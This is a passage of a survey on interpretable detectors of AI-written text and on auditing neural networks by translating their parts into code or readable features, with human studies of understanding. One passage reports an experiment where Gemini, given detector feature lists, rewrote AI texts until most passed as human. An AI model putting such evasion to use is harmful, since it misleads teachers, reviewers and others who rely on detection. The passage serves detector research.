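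The fine-tuned Gemma was nearly perfect on familiar text but scored almost 23 points lower on the largest unfamiliar set. The original Gemma's features, with retrained autoencoders, scored 7 points lower than the fine-tuned Gemma on familiar text but 17 points higher on the unfamiliar set. The gap there was larger when each detector could wrongly flag only 5 percent of human texts, a limit suited to cases where the result may be used to accuse someone. The original Gemma's features then caught 89 percent of the AI-written texts, compared with 53 percent for the fine-tuned Gemma and 34 percent for gram2vec.

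Filtering by description score doesn't explain this result. Without the filter, the best version's scores on unfamiliar text change by less than one point, and the version built on the fine-tuned Gemma used the same filter but mostly failed where that network failed. The advantage seems to come from the original Gemma. Dugan and colleagues suggest that it had already learned to separate AI text from human text without being trained to, although they leave the question to future work. Scher (2024) gives a possible reason in *Initial experiments using SAEs to help detect AI generated text*. Language models are trained to predict the next word, which is easier if they can identify the kind of source the text comes from.

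Fine-tuning rewards any cue that works on the training texts. The fine-tuned Gemma had far more highly predictive features than the original on familiar text, but on unfamiliar text they were no more predictive than the original's.

It is less clear that the autoencoder itself helps. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, also used the original Gemma and the COLING data, and got better results from autoencoder features than from raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found otherwise on a wide range of other tasks. In eight tests where the new texts differed systematically from the training texts, classifiers on autoencoder features often did worse than classifiers on raw activations. Dugan and colleagues did not include a linear classifier on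 the original Gemma's raw activations in their comparison, so a detector without any readable features might have done just as well.

The test collection is also only partly "unfamiliar". Dugan and colleagues point out that arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia articles and question-and-answer texts appear in both the training and the test collections.

### How well gram2vec represents code features

Gram2vec is meant for comparing authors' styles, not for detecting AI text, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that specialised neural networks compare styles better. At the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common, gram2vec was wrong 27.6 percent of the time and a neural network 15.5 percent.

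The linear classifier also limited gram2vec's performance. When Dugan and colleagues replaced it with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, gram2vec's F1 rose from 77.9 to 87.1 on familiar text and from 73.5 to 82.1 on RAID. It fell slightly on the largest unfamiliar COLING set, from 72.0 to 70.1. The learned features gained much less from the same change, which suggests that gram2vec's features are more informative in combination than separately. With XGBoost, however, an auditor would lose the linear classifier's simple list of weights.

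gram2vec did much better on peer reviews. Dugan and colleagues trained detectors on reviews by one language model and tested them on reviews by four others, then repeated this with a different training model. Of the eight results, gram2vec beat the fine-tuned Gemma in five. It beat the filtered features of the fine-tuned Gemma in seven, though the original Gemma's features stayed ahead of it throughout.

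A smaller experiment shows that the choice of code features can greatly affect detection. Scher took abstracts of scientific papers, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5, and cut each to 49 tokens. A linear classifier on autoencoder features from GPT-2 had an F1 of 94.4. With 12 standard measures, such as readability and the number of nouns, the F1 was 66.1, but with counts of words and short phrases it was 90.9. Code that counts a phrase is about as easy to read as any code, but that classifier used more than 100,000 counts.

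In the version of gram2vec that Zeng and colleagues describe, 443 of 680 features (about 65 percent) also depend on a learned component. These features count grammatical labels produced by spaCy, whose English parsers are neural networks trained on sentences that linguists labelled.

In one of their examples, a collection of text messages scored 6.72 standard deviations above average for coordinating conjunctions followed by subordinating ones, because of two phrases, one of which was "but why is that her name". Grammars usually class "why" in a direct question as an adverb, so the parser appears to have mislabelled it, and reading the counting code would not reveal such an error.

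*Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025) also combines gram2vec with a neural network. It starts with gram2vec's estimate of how similar two texts are, then adds a correction from the network. In one example, gram2vec's estimate is 0.09 and the correction is 0.29, so the correction, which nobody can read, is about three times as large as the readable estimate.

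### Rewriting a text to test a description

Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were accurate enough to act on. They took 500 human and 500 AI texts from each of two collections, COLING and a set of peer reviews. For each text, they chose up to 50 active features, gave Gemini one description at a time, and asked it to rewrite the text to remove only the described property.

If the description is right, the rewrite should change the detector's output about as much as setting the feature to zero. The table shows how closely the two effects agreed across features that passed the filter. A correlation of 1 means both effects rank the features in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

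| Learned features from | COLING | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma, ready-made autoencoders | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Original Gemma, retrained autoencoders | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Without the filter, every correlation was lower, ranging from 0.36 to 0.54 for COLING and from 0.69 to 0.76 for peer reviews. Among the filtered features of the fine-tuned Gemma on peer reviews, the correlation rose from 0.78 for the quarter with the lowest description scores to 0.87 for the quarter with the highest. This is better evidence for description scores than that in the previous section, because higher scores went with more accurate edits.

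Part of the weakness on COLING comes from the test. Many common features there respond to punctuation, and removing all the full stops from a text changes much else too. For one feature described as responding to full stops and apostrophes, the rewrites barely changed its activation. Other rewrites changed too much. Setting a feature for capitalised words to zero lowered the AI score by 0.23 on average, but rewriting the text to remove such words lowered it by 1.60, presumably because the new wording affected other features. A rank correlation can be high even when the sizes of the effects differ this much.

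Dugan and colleagues then gave Gemini whole lists of features and asked it to make AI-written texts pass as human with few edits. On COLING, the edited texts fooled the detectors 53 to 63 percent of the time after three rounds with feature lists, compared with 5 to 9 percent when Gemini was given only a general request to sound human. On peer reviews, the success rate after three rounds ranged from 20 to 97 percent. The lists evidently covered much of what the detectors relied on, but they also marked the passages where each feature was active, so Gemini could have succeeded without accurate descriptions of the features. The result also suggests a weakness of readable detectors, since anyone who can see the reasons for a verdict can use them to avoid detection.

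### Descriptions as regular expressions

In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues asked language models to turn some of the descriptions into regular expressions, short patterns that a program can search for. For example, the pattern `\bthorough\b` matches only the word "thorough". The researchers then compared where each pattern matched with where the feature was active.

About half of the features tested matched a regular expression almost perfectly, with an F1 of at least 99.5. A regular expression is a very small code feature, so for these features a line of code could do nearly the same job as the network. The test covered only a subset of the features, and those that respond to a single word or symbol are the easiest to write as regular expressions.

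The descriptions of the other half were too broad, to varying degrees. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, a language model will probably describe the feature as responding to "Tom", and the description will get a perfect score. The mistake becomes visible only in text where "Tom" appears without "Hello".

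One of their own examples shows how a loose description can mislead. The detector gave a paragraph Llama had written about a newborn's blood tests an 89 percent chance of being AI-written. The largest contribution, 2.10, came from a feature whose description mentions phrases that AI models use when declining personal questions. The paragraph contains no such refusal, but the feature was active on "Please note that", among other places. Without its contribution the estimate would have been about 51 percent, so a person who appealed the verdict would have received a misleading reason for it.

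People disagree about what features mean even when they study them directly. Kuznetsov and colleagues read the texts that most activated two of the features they found most useful, and linked one to excessive complexity and the other to assertive claims. A public database describes the same two features as responding to mathematical expressions and to keywords about diabetes. Scher once thought that a feature concerned attacks and security, but later decided that it responded to grammatical mistakes. The automatic description linked it to data analysis and technology.

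### The double colon in peer reviews

Dugan and colleagues paired peer reviews from two machine learning conferences with reviews written by language models. Every detector they trained was nearly perfect on reviews by the same model that wrote its training examples. Even gram2vec had an F1 of 99.6 for GPT-4o and 99.4 for Llama. They suspected that something in the data made the task too easy, so they listed the features that mattered most to the detector built on the fine-tuned Gemma, keeping only those whose descriptions scored above 0.85.

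| Feature | Evidence for | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold heading | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | GPT-4o | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | Llama | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | Human | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing parenthesis, then a full stop | Human | 45,779 | 30 |

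In this collection, a review with the double colon is almost certainly by GPT-4o. But only about half of GPT-4o's reviews contain it, so the double colon alone can't account for a near-perfect score.

The collection stores each section of a review separately. Dugan and colleagues added the bold headings when they joined the sections, and did so for both human and AI reviews, expecting this to make formatting less useful as a cue. The counts don't show whether the colons are a habit of GPT-4o's or come from how someone prompted it or stored its answers.

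gram2vec would have been less help in finding this. It counts punctuation marks, but it has no feature for a double colon after a heading, so the most an auditor could have learned is that colons mattered. The autoencoder produced a feature for a cue that nobody had thought to look for, which is the use that Peng and colleagues recommend.

### Quotation marks in the Ghostbuster data

Code features can also expose such cues when a language model writes them for the task. Poesia and Sampaio tested LeaPR, their method for generating code features, on essays, stories and news articles by people, ChatGPT and Claude. The texts come from the developers of Ghostbuster, a detector that relies on neural networks. LeaPR's best forest had an F1 of 98.8, compared with 99.0 for Ghostbuster and 98.1 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa network. The other three LeaPR forests scored between 97.7 and 98.6.

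All these scores are for familiar text. In Dugan and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned Gemma's F1 fell from 98.0 on familiar text to 75.2 on unfamiliar text, so LeaPR's 98.8 may also be lower on unfamiliar text.

Poesia and Sampaio calculated SHAP values on 150 training texts to see which features the best forest relied on. One of the top three was the share of quotation marks that are curly instead of straight. This share was 0 or 1 in nearly all human texts, probably because a person's software uses one style throughout, while AI texts often mixed the two. Another was the share of characters inside parentheses. Almost all texts where this share exceeded 10 percent were written by people.

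According to the comment on the quotation-mark feature, curly marks indicate published or edited text. That may be why the language model proposed the feature, but in the forest a mixture of styles is what points to AI. A decision tree can pick out this middle range with two tests, such as "above 0.05" and "below 0.95", whereas a linear classifier gives the feature a single weight, so the score can only rise or only fall as the feature goes from 0 to 1. Some of the gap between LeaPR's result and gram2vec's may therefore come from the predictor instead of the features.

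The two results are hard to compare because they come from different texts and different generators. Neither team ran the experiment that would settle the comparison, in which a language model writes code features for the COLING texts and those features are tested on the same unfamiliar sets as Gemma's learned features.

### Whether formatting cues are shortcuts

Dugan and colleagues argue that auditors should decide case by case whether to remove formatting cues, because a detector can legitimately use unusual formatting if AI models produce it consistently. They disagree with Kantamneni and colleagues, who, by their account, regarded formatting cues as spurious and recommended removing all of them.

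The disagreement is partly about facts, since a cue is a shortcut only if it stops working elsewhere. Detectors trained on GPT-4o's reviews with the filtered features of the fine-tuned Gemma had an F1 of 99.9 on GPT-4o's own reviews and 99.2 on Qwen's, but 89.2 on Claude's and 88.8 on Gemini's. At least some of the cues must therefore be peculiar to certain models. These scores don't show whether the double colon is one of them, but testing that feature alone on each model's reviews would.

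Cues can fail across model generations as well as between companies. Kuznetsov and colleagues found two features that worked well on text from most modern models but did worse than chance on text from older ones such as Flan and T0.

How plausible a cue looks is a poor guide to whether it will fail. Some of the strongest features in the detector with ready-made autoencoders respond to web page code and software licences, which are topics and not signs of AI writing. Dugan and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors built on the original Gemma may rely more on such shortcuts. Yet this detector did better than the fine-tuned Gemma on all three unfamiliar sets. The training and test collections overlap in subject matter, which could explain the result. If so, the same features might fail on texts about new subjects.

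Even a reliable cue can be a bad reason to accuse someone. A student who pastes quotations from several websites into an essay may end up with both kinds of quotation mark, and a detector that relies on this cue would be more likely to flag the essay as AI-written.

Deleting one feature is not always enough to remove a cue. Two of the top three features in LeaPR's forest concern quotation marks and are strongly correlated, so without one the forest could rely on the other. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a broader approach on three tasks where classifiers on autoencoder features had failed on new kinds of text. They asked a language model to rank the eight most important features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then dropped the least relevant. For a classifier meant to recognise the phrase "living room", the lowest-ranked feature was described as relating to scientific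 experiments. Keeping only the top-ranked feature improved results on two of the three tasks, which suggests that descriptions can sometimes be used to identify a shortcut before new test data is available.

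## Experiments that translate parts of a network into code

An auditor could read a learned feature like a code feature if someone wrote a program that computed the same thing. Dugan and colleagues' regular expressions came close to doing this for features that respond to a single word or symbol. Other researchers have tried to translate larger parts of networks, and some also ran the program inside the network in place of the original part.

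### Programs for attention heads

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information it takes from each available token. In most language models, the available tokens are the current token and the ones before it.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, looked for programs that predict these weights from the text alone. They studied 1,664 heads in four language models, in six steps:

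1. Run the model on simple short stories and record each head's weights.
2. Give another language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the largest weights, and ask for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the weights.
3. Show it the sentences on which the function did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
4. Keep whichever version does better on new text.
5. Try the programs on other heads too, and match each head with the one that fits it best.
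6. Put that program's weights into the model in place of the head's own, and measure how the model's predictions change.

The programs cost about $150 in total. The fifth step made a large difference. For 95.8 percent of GPT-2's heads and 99.9 percent of TinyLlama's, the best program had been written for a different head.

Hayes and colleagues scored each program by intersection over union. For every pair of tokens, they compared the head's attention weight with the program's, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a program gives the first token a weight of 1. The smaller weights add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.54, although the program misplaces only 30 percent of the attention.

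The best programs averaged 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B, though an appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 0.61 and 0.67. A score of 0.69 means that a program misplaced about 18 percent of a head's attention. The programs fitted much less well for BERT, an older model whose tokens can also attend to later ones.

### Running the programs inside the network

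Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. When Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-fitting 25 percent of heads with programs, perplexity rose by an average of 16 percent in the best case they report, enough to raise a perplexity of 10 to 11.6. Scores on six question-answering tests did not fall significantly until programs had replaced 30 to 40 percent of the heads. However, each test had only 200 questions, so a loss of a few percentage points could have gone undetected.

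A network may not need all its heads, so Hayes and colleagues also tried deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did at every level tested, which suggests that the programs reproduced something these models use. In TinyLlama, deletion did no more harm than replacement until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On the question-answering tests, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results up to about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's.

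Hayes and colleagues think many of the best-fitting heads are attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first token and contribute little. Because these heads do so little, they are easy to write as code, but translating them saves an auditor hardly any work. The type of program still matters. When the researchers replaced fewer than a tenth of the heads with programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent.

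The programs also predict only which tokens a head draws on, while the network's learned weights still determine what information it takes from them. Some programs may depend on a learned component too, since the language model could use spaCy, the grammar software that gram2vec uses.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead translated the features in a head's output. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from GPT-2's heads, then wrote each feature as a list of rules. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" activates a feature that promotes the word "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses the feature. Someone who read only the passages that activate the feature would miss this exception, because the feature is off whenever the exception applies.

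About 100 rules of the first kind were enough to describe most features well, though features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less closely. A hundred rules is a lot to read for one feature. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared the passages that activated a feature most strongly with passages that didn't activate it at all.

### Extracting whole programs from small networks

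Earlier researchers translated whole networks, but very small ones. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the internal states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the bit to write down and the bit to carry. Once the clusters have labels, a table can show which state follows which, and a search can find a short formula that reproduces the table.

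This method produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks, all of which a network had already learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 of the 62 but failed on 13 that this method solved.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extended the idea to a transformer designed for extraction, whose components each handle only a few numbers. It did about as well as the recurrent networks on the tasks common to both, and could also handle continuous quantities.

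In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers, trained in the ordinary way, into RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A literal translation can be exact if the step that rescales the network's activations behaves like a fixed linear formula. It can also be extremely long, so the method then removes every part that hardly affects the output. For two networks that find the most frequent character in a string, the literal translations had 56 lines and 16,201,616 lines. Both were reduced to equivalent three-line programs, which calculate each character's share of the string and choose the character with the largest share.

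Huang and colleagues counted a translation as faithful if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90 percent of inputs. By that standard, they succeeded on the algorithmic tasks where the network also worked on strings longer than those in its training data, and on 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) where it did. They failed whenever the network did not work on longer strings, and suspect that such networks rely on many entangled rules of thumb. Auditors have most reason to check these networks, because they work only on inputs like those in their training data. Huang and colleagues also doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, although parts of one might be.

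### Transformers trained to become programs

Another way to get a program is to restrict the network from the start. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers whose components read named variables and work like lookup tables, so that software could convert the trained models into Python. They acknowledged that the programs can still be complicated and unintuitive.

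Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined several such programs. One labels each number in a list with how often it appears. It was right on every list in its test set, but given seven 4s, it answered six. The code showed that the program had counted the 4s correctly but could only give answers taken from the training data, the largest of which was six.

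Lee and colleagues then ran a similar model on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It got 42 wrong, about one in 8,000, and each had a value appearing six or seven times. After they added larger counts to the training data, five retrained models got every list right. Reading the code explained one of the errors, and testing every list showed how many there were and that retraining fixed them.

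A longer program, which ranks values by how often they appear, was harder to follow. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. The scores for the second place show where it went wrong:

| Contribution | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count of 4s | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

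The feature computed the count correctly, but the predictor's weights on it reversed the result. Lee and colleagues could trace individual mistakes like this one, but they did not recover the whole method of the program, which had more than 2,000 lines.

Conversion can also lose accuracy. During training, a component may blend several inputs, but the program must choose one. A network partway through training solved 90.5 percent of addition problems, while the program extracted from it solved 14.2 percent.

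### Game-playing networks copied into trees

Kohler and colleagues made their Atari programs by copying neural networks that already played well. They first fitted a decision tree to a network's moves. Then they let the tree play, recorded what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, and fitted a new tree to the enlarged data. The added data included situations that the tree's mistakes led to and that the network would rarely reach. They fitted ten trees this way, kept the best and converted it into Python.

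In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the vertical position of the opponent's paddle, which was 99.9 percent correlated with the ball's. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. The program played ordinary Pong as well as before, and it no longer did worse in a version where the opponent stays still after returning the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the original program rarely brought divers to the surface, because the game gives no reward for collecting them. With one added line, it saved at least one diver in 98.5 percent of cases, up from 18.6 percent.

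These edits corrected the programs but left the original networks unchanged. The Pong program doesn't prove that its network relied on the opponent's position, because a tree could imitate the network almost equally well using either position. Rudin made the same objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS. To settle the question, someone would have to run the network itself against an opponent that stays still.

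In a later study, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues made about 40,000 copies of game-playing and control networks, using trees, linear formulas and small networks. No type of copy offered the best balance of performance and simplicity on every task. The copies almost always matched the originals on simple control problems, but on average did worse on simulated robots and Atari games.

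### Networks with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained networks with so few connections that people could trace them, instead of translating a network after training. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

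They then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The part that remained is the circuit for that task. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

One circuit with only nine connections determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

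Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the network would close a very long nested list with one bracket instead of two, because the list's length would dilute the average. The full network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability, which nobody could read.

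Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and they think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A researcher also needed about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied by hand. A year later, Barez and colleagues still call it a challenge to keep these networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

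A circuit explains a network's behavior only on the task that researchers chose. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights can be explained across all kinds of text. A language model wrote a short Python function to identify where a weight matters. If the function is right, removing the weight only in those places should cause most of the harm that removing it everywhere would, and removing it everywhere else should cause little.

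On new text, about 15 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' network passed reliably, as did 10 percent in another sparse network. In two ordinary networks, 1.5 and 0.4 percent did. Sparse training helps a great deal by this measure, but most of the remaining weights still have no short explanation.

### What an audit of a surrogate covers

When a program imitates a network that stays in use, an audit of the program covers the network only on inputs where the two agree. If they agree on 99 percent of a million inputs, they disagree on 10,000, and reading the program doesn't show what the network does on those. A fault that affects one input in 10,000 would affect 100 of the million, and all 100 could be among the disagreements. The program could then be free of the fault, and an auditor who read every line would not find it. This is a realistic risk because a short program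 leaves out exceptions, and a rare fault is often an exception.

An auditor can run the code and the part of the network it translates on the same inputs, and examine the disagreements first. Inputs that nobody has tried are a bigger problem. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing none in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a disagreement, an auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests.

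A simplified version of a network that matches the original on the inputs tested may not match it on other kinds of input. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that simplified versions of transformers matched the originals better on familiar kinds of data than on new ones. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new data that the original handled. In other cases it did better than the original, so auditing it would have made the original look safer than it was.

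A surrogate is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, an undated student project by Tey and Jiang, produced a short program that matched 87 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations on whether to buy a house. The program recommends buying houses that cost less than 150,000, have more than 1,000 square feet and are more than 0.2 distance units from a school. The last condition is odd, and an auditor can't tell from the program whether it reflects Gemini's behaviour or a poor fit, but could check by asking Gemini about the same house at several distances. If the recommendation changed, that would be a finding about Gemini, even if the program fitted badly elsewhere. Gao and colleagues likewise confirmed their prediction about long lists by testing the full network.

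The gap disappears if the program replaces the component in use, because the audit then covers the code that runs. Kohler and colleagues' programs can replace the whole network that selects the moves, but they perform somewhat worse on harder games. Hayes and colleagues' replacements are much less complete. With a quarter of GPT-2's heads replaced, an auditor could read the code that determines which tokens those 36 heads draw on. The other 108 heads, and the layers that process the output of all the heads, would still consist of learned features.

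## Experiments with people who read features

An audit depends on what its readers understand, which description scores and program accuracy don't measure. Researchers have tested people's understanding by asking them to predict when a feature is active, what a function returns or what a model will output.

### A small language for describing learned features

Plain-English descriptions of learned features are often wordy or vague. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), Boggust, Ren and colleagues replaced them with a small formal language. Its main building blocks are symbols (exact text), lexemes (any form of a word) and fields (any member of a category). A description can put these in sequence, offer alternatives or limit them to a context. For example:

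- `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` matches "expected to" and "expects to".
- `@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])` matches "seven months" in a text about a prison sentence, but not in one about a pregnancy.

An ordinary program can't run these code-like descriptions, because someone has to judge what belongs to a field or a context. They still describe learned features, and they can be wrong.

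A language model wrote semantic regexes and plain descriptions for the same features of GPT-2. The semantic regexes had slightly lower description scores (0.81 against 0.86). They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 across all the networks tested. Their wording was more consistent, which makes duplicate features easier to spot. When the language model described one feature several times from different samples of text, it produced identical semantic regexes 33.6 percent of the time and never produced identical plain descriptions.

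Boggust and colleagues tested which format people understood better by recruiting 24 AI experts from their own organisation. Each expert read three plain descriptions and three semantic regexes, each for a different feature. For each one, the expert wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. For example, activations of 20, 12 and 5 on the phrases and 3 on the near miss would give a score of 17.

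On 9 of the 12 features, people who read the semantic regex scored as well as or better than those who read the plain description. This is weak evidence that semantic regexes are easier to understand. Only about six people saw each feature in each format, and if the formats were equally good and never tied, people who read the semantic regex would still score higher on at least nine features about 7 percent of the time.

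Individual answers show how extra words in a description can mislead readers. The plain description of the "expected to" feature added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction, so one expert offered, as a near miss, a sentence about someone who didn't know what "expected to" meant. That sentence expresses no anticipation, but it strongly activated the feature because it contains the phrase. Another expert read about times "in the 'p.m.' format" and wrote evening times without "p.m.". Everyone who saw `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their answers.

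Plain-language descriptions did substantially better than semantic regexes on two features, because the regexes were accurate but too brief. One feature responded to days of the week within full sentences. Many people who read `[:field days of the week:]` wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The plain-language description mentioned days "indicating specific events", which prompted people to write longer phrases.

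Boggust and colleagues chose the 12 features by hand, after excluding any whose description in either format scored 75 percent or less. They wanted to test the format, so they needed accurate descriptions. An auditor has no guarantee that a description is accurate, and a clearer format could make a false one more convincing.

### Locating and naming the features of vision models

Researchers studying image networks often show people examples of what activates a feature and let them work out its meaning. In an earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people saw the images that activated a feature most and least, then chose which of two new images also activated it. They were right 83 percent of the time for a network called ResNet-50 and 80 percent for another, ViT-B/32.

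Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that people could pass this test by elimination. If the least activating images all show corn, the new image with corn in it is probably the wrong answer, whatever the feature responds to. They repeated the test with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature, in place of the most activating ones. Without elimination, people should have been guessing and scored 50 percent. People scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32.

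Elimination could therefore account for 10 of ResNet-50's 33 percentage points above chance, but only about 4 of ViT-B/32's 30. Against these new baselines, ViT-B/32's features are more understandable than ResNet-50's, which reverses the original ranking.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people could not solve by eliminating wrong answers. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision models and selected the ones that mattered most to the models' classifications. For each feature, people saw an artificial image that strongly activates it and nine photographs, with heatmaps showing where the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described it in their own words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

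In the table, a location score of 50 means that a typical click was no better than chance, and 100 is the maximum. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were, where 1 means identical.

| Model | Trained on | Location score | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
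| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People located features far better than chance in every model, so learned features are at least partly understandable. But people were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately and agreed on least. Auditors therefore can't safely rely on their own sense of having understood a feature.

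Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored higher, probably because a feature that responds to a whole scene gives people nothing in particular to point at. A model's accuracy at classifying images did not predict how well people understood its features, although six models are too few to rule out a link. The heatmaps also only estimate where a feature is active, but when Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with heatmaps made another way, the models ranked in broadly the same order.

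Naming a feature can be easier than predicting when it is active. For *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues asked 16 people to describe two features of a vision model and then predict how active each would be in new images. Most people identified "branches" and "water", as did a language model. The average correlation between people's predictions and the true activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Individual results varied widely, and two features are too few to generalise from. Still, two auditors could agree on a feature's name but disagree about when it is active.

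### Predicting a readable model and correcting its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model with readable features and weights is easier to check. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The features were ordinary columns of data, such as floor area, so the experiments don't test whether people can understand code or learned features.

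One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some people saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and all eight of their features, and the two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of the apartments. Differences in people's answers therefore came from how the model was presented.

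In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed its predictions best. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

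The experiment also tested whether people noticed a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it added $700,000 more for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms than for one of the same size with a single bathroom. People who saw the weights could have worked this out, yet they corrected the inflated price less than people who didn't see them.

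Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then varied the set-up to find out why.

| Experiment | People | Change from the first experiment | Who corrected the mistake more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | People who couldn't see the weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | People who couldn't see the weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
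| 4, without a warning | 397 | People didn't guess the model's prediction | People who couldn't see the weights |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual apartment | No significant difference |

The results fit better with the idea that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself than with the idea that guessing the model's prediction left them with an inflated price in mind. The effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the prediction. Warning people about the odd combination of rooms removed the difference and helped them correct the mistake.

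The amount of information may matter too. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight features and their weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate price estimates of their own. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only after the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than the results of their planned tests. But eight weights is not many; Saveliev and colleagues' DNA models have ten features, and CLIPPER's rule sets often have about as many rules.

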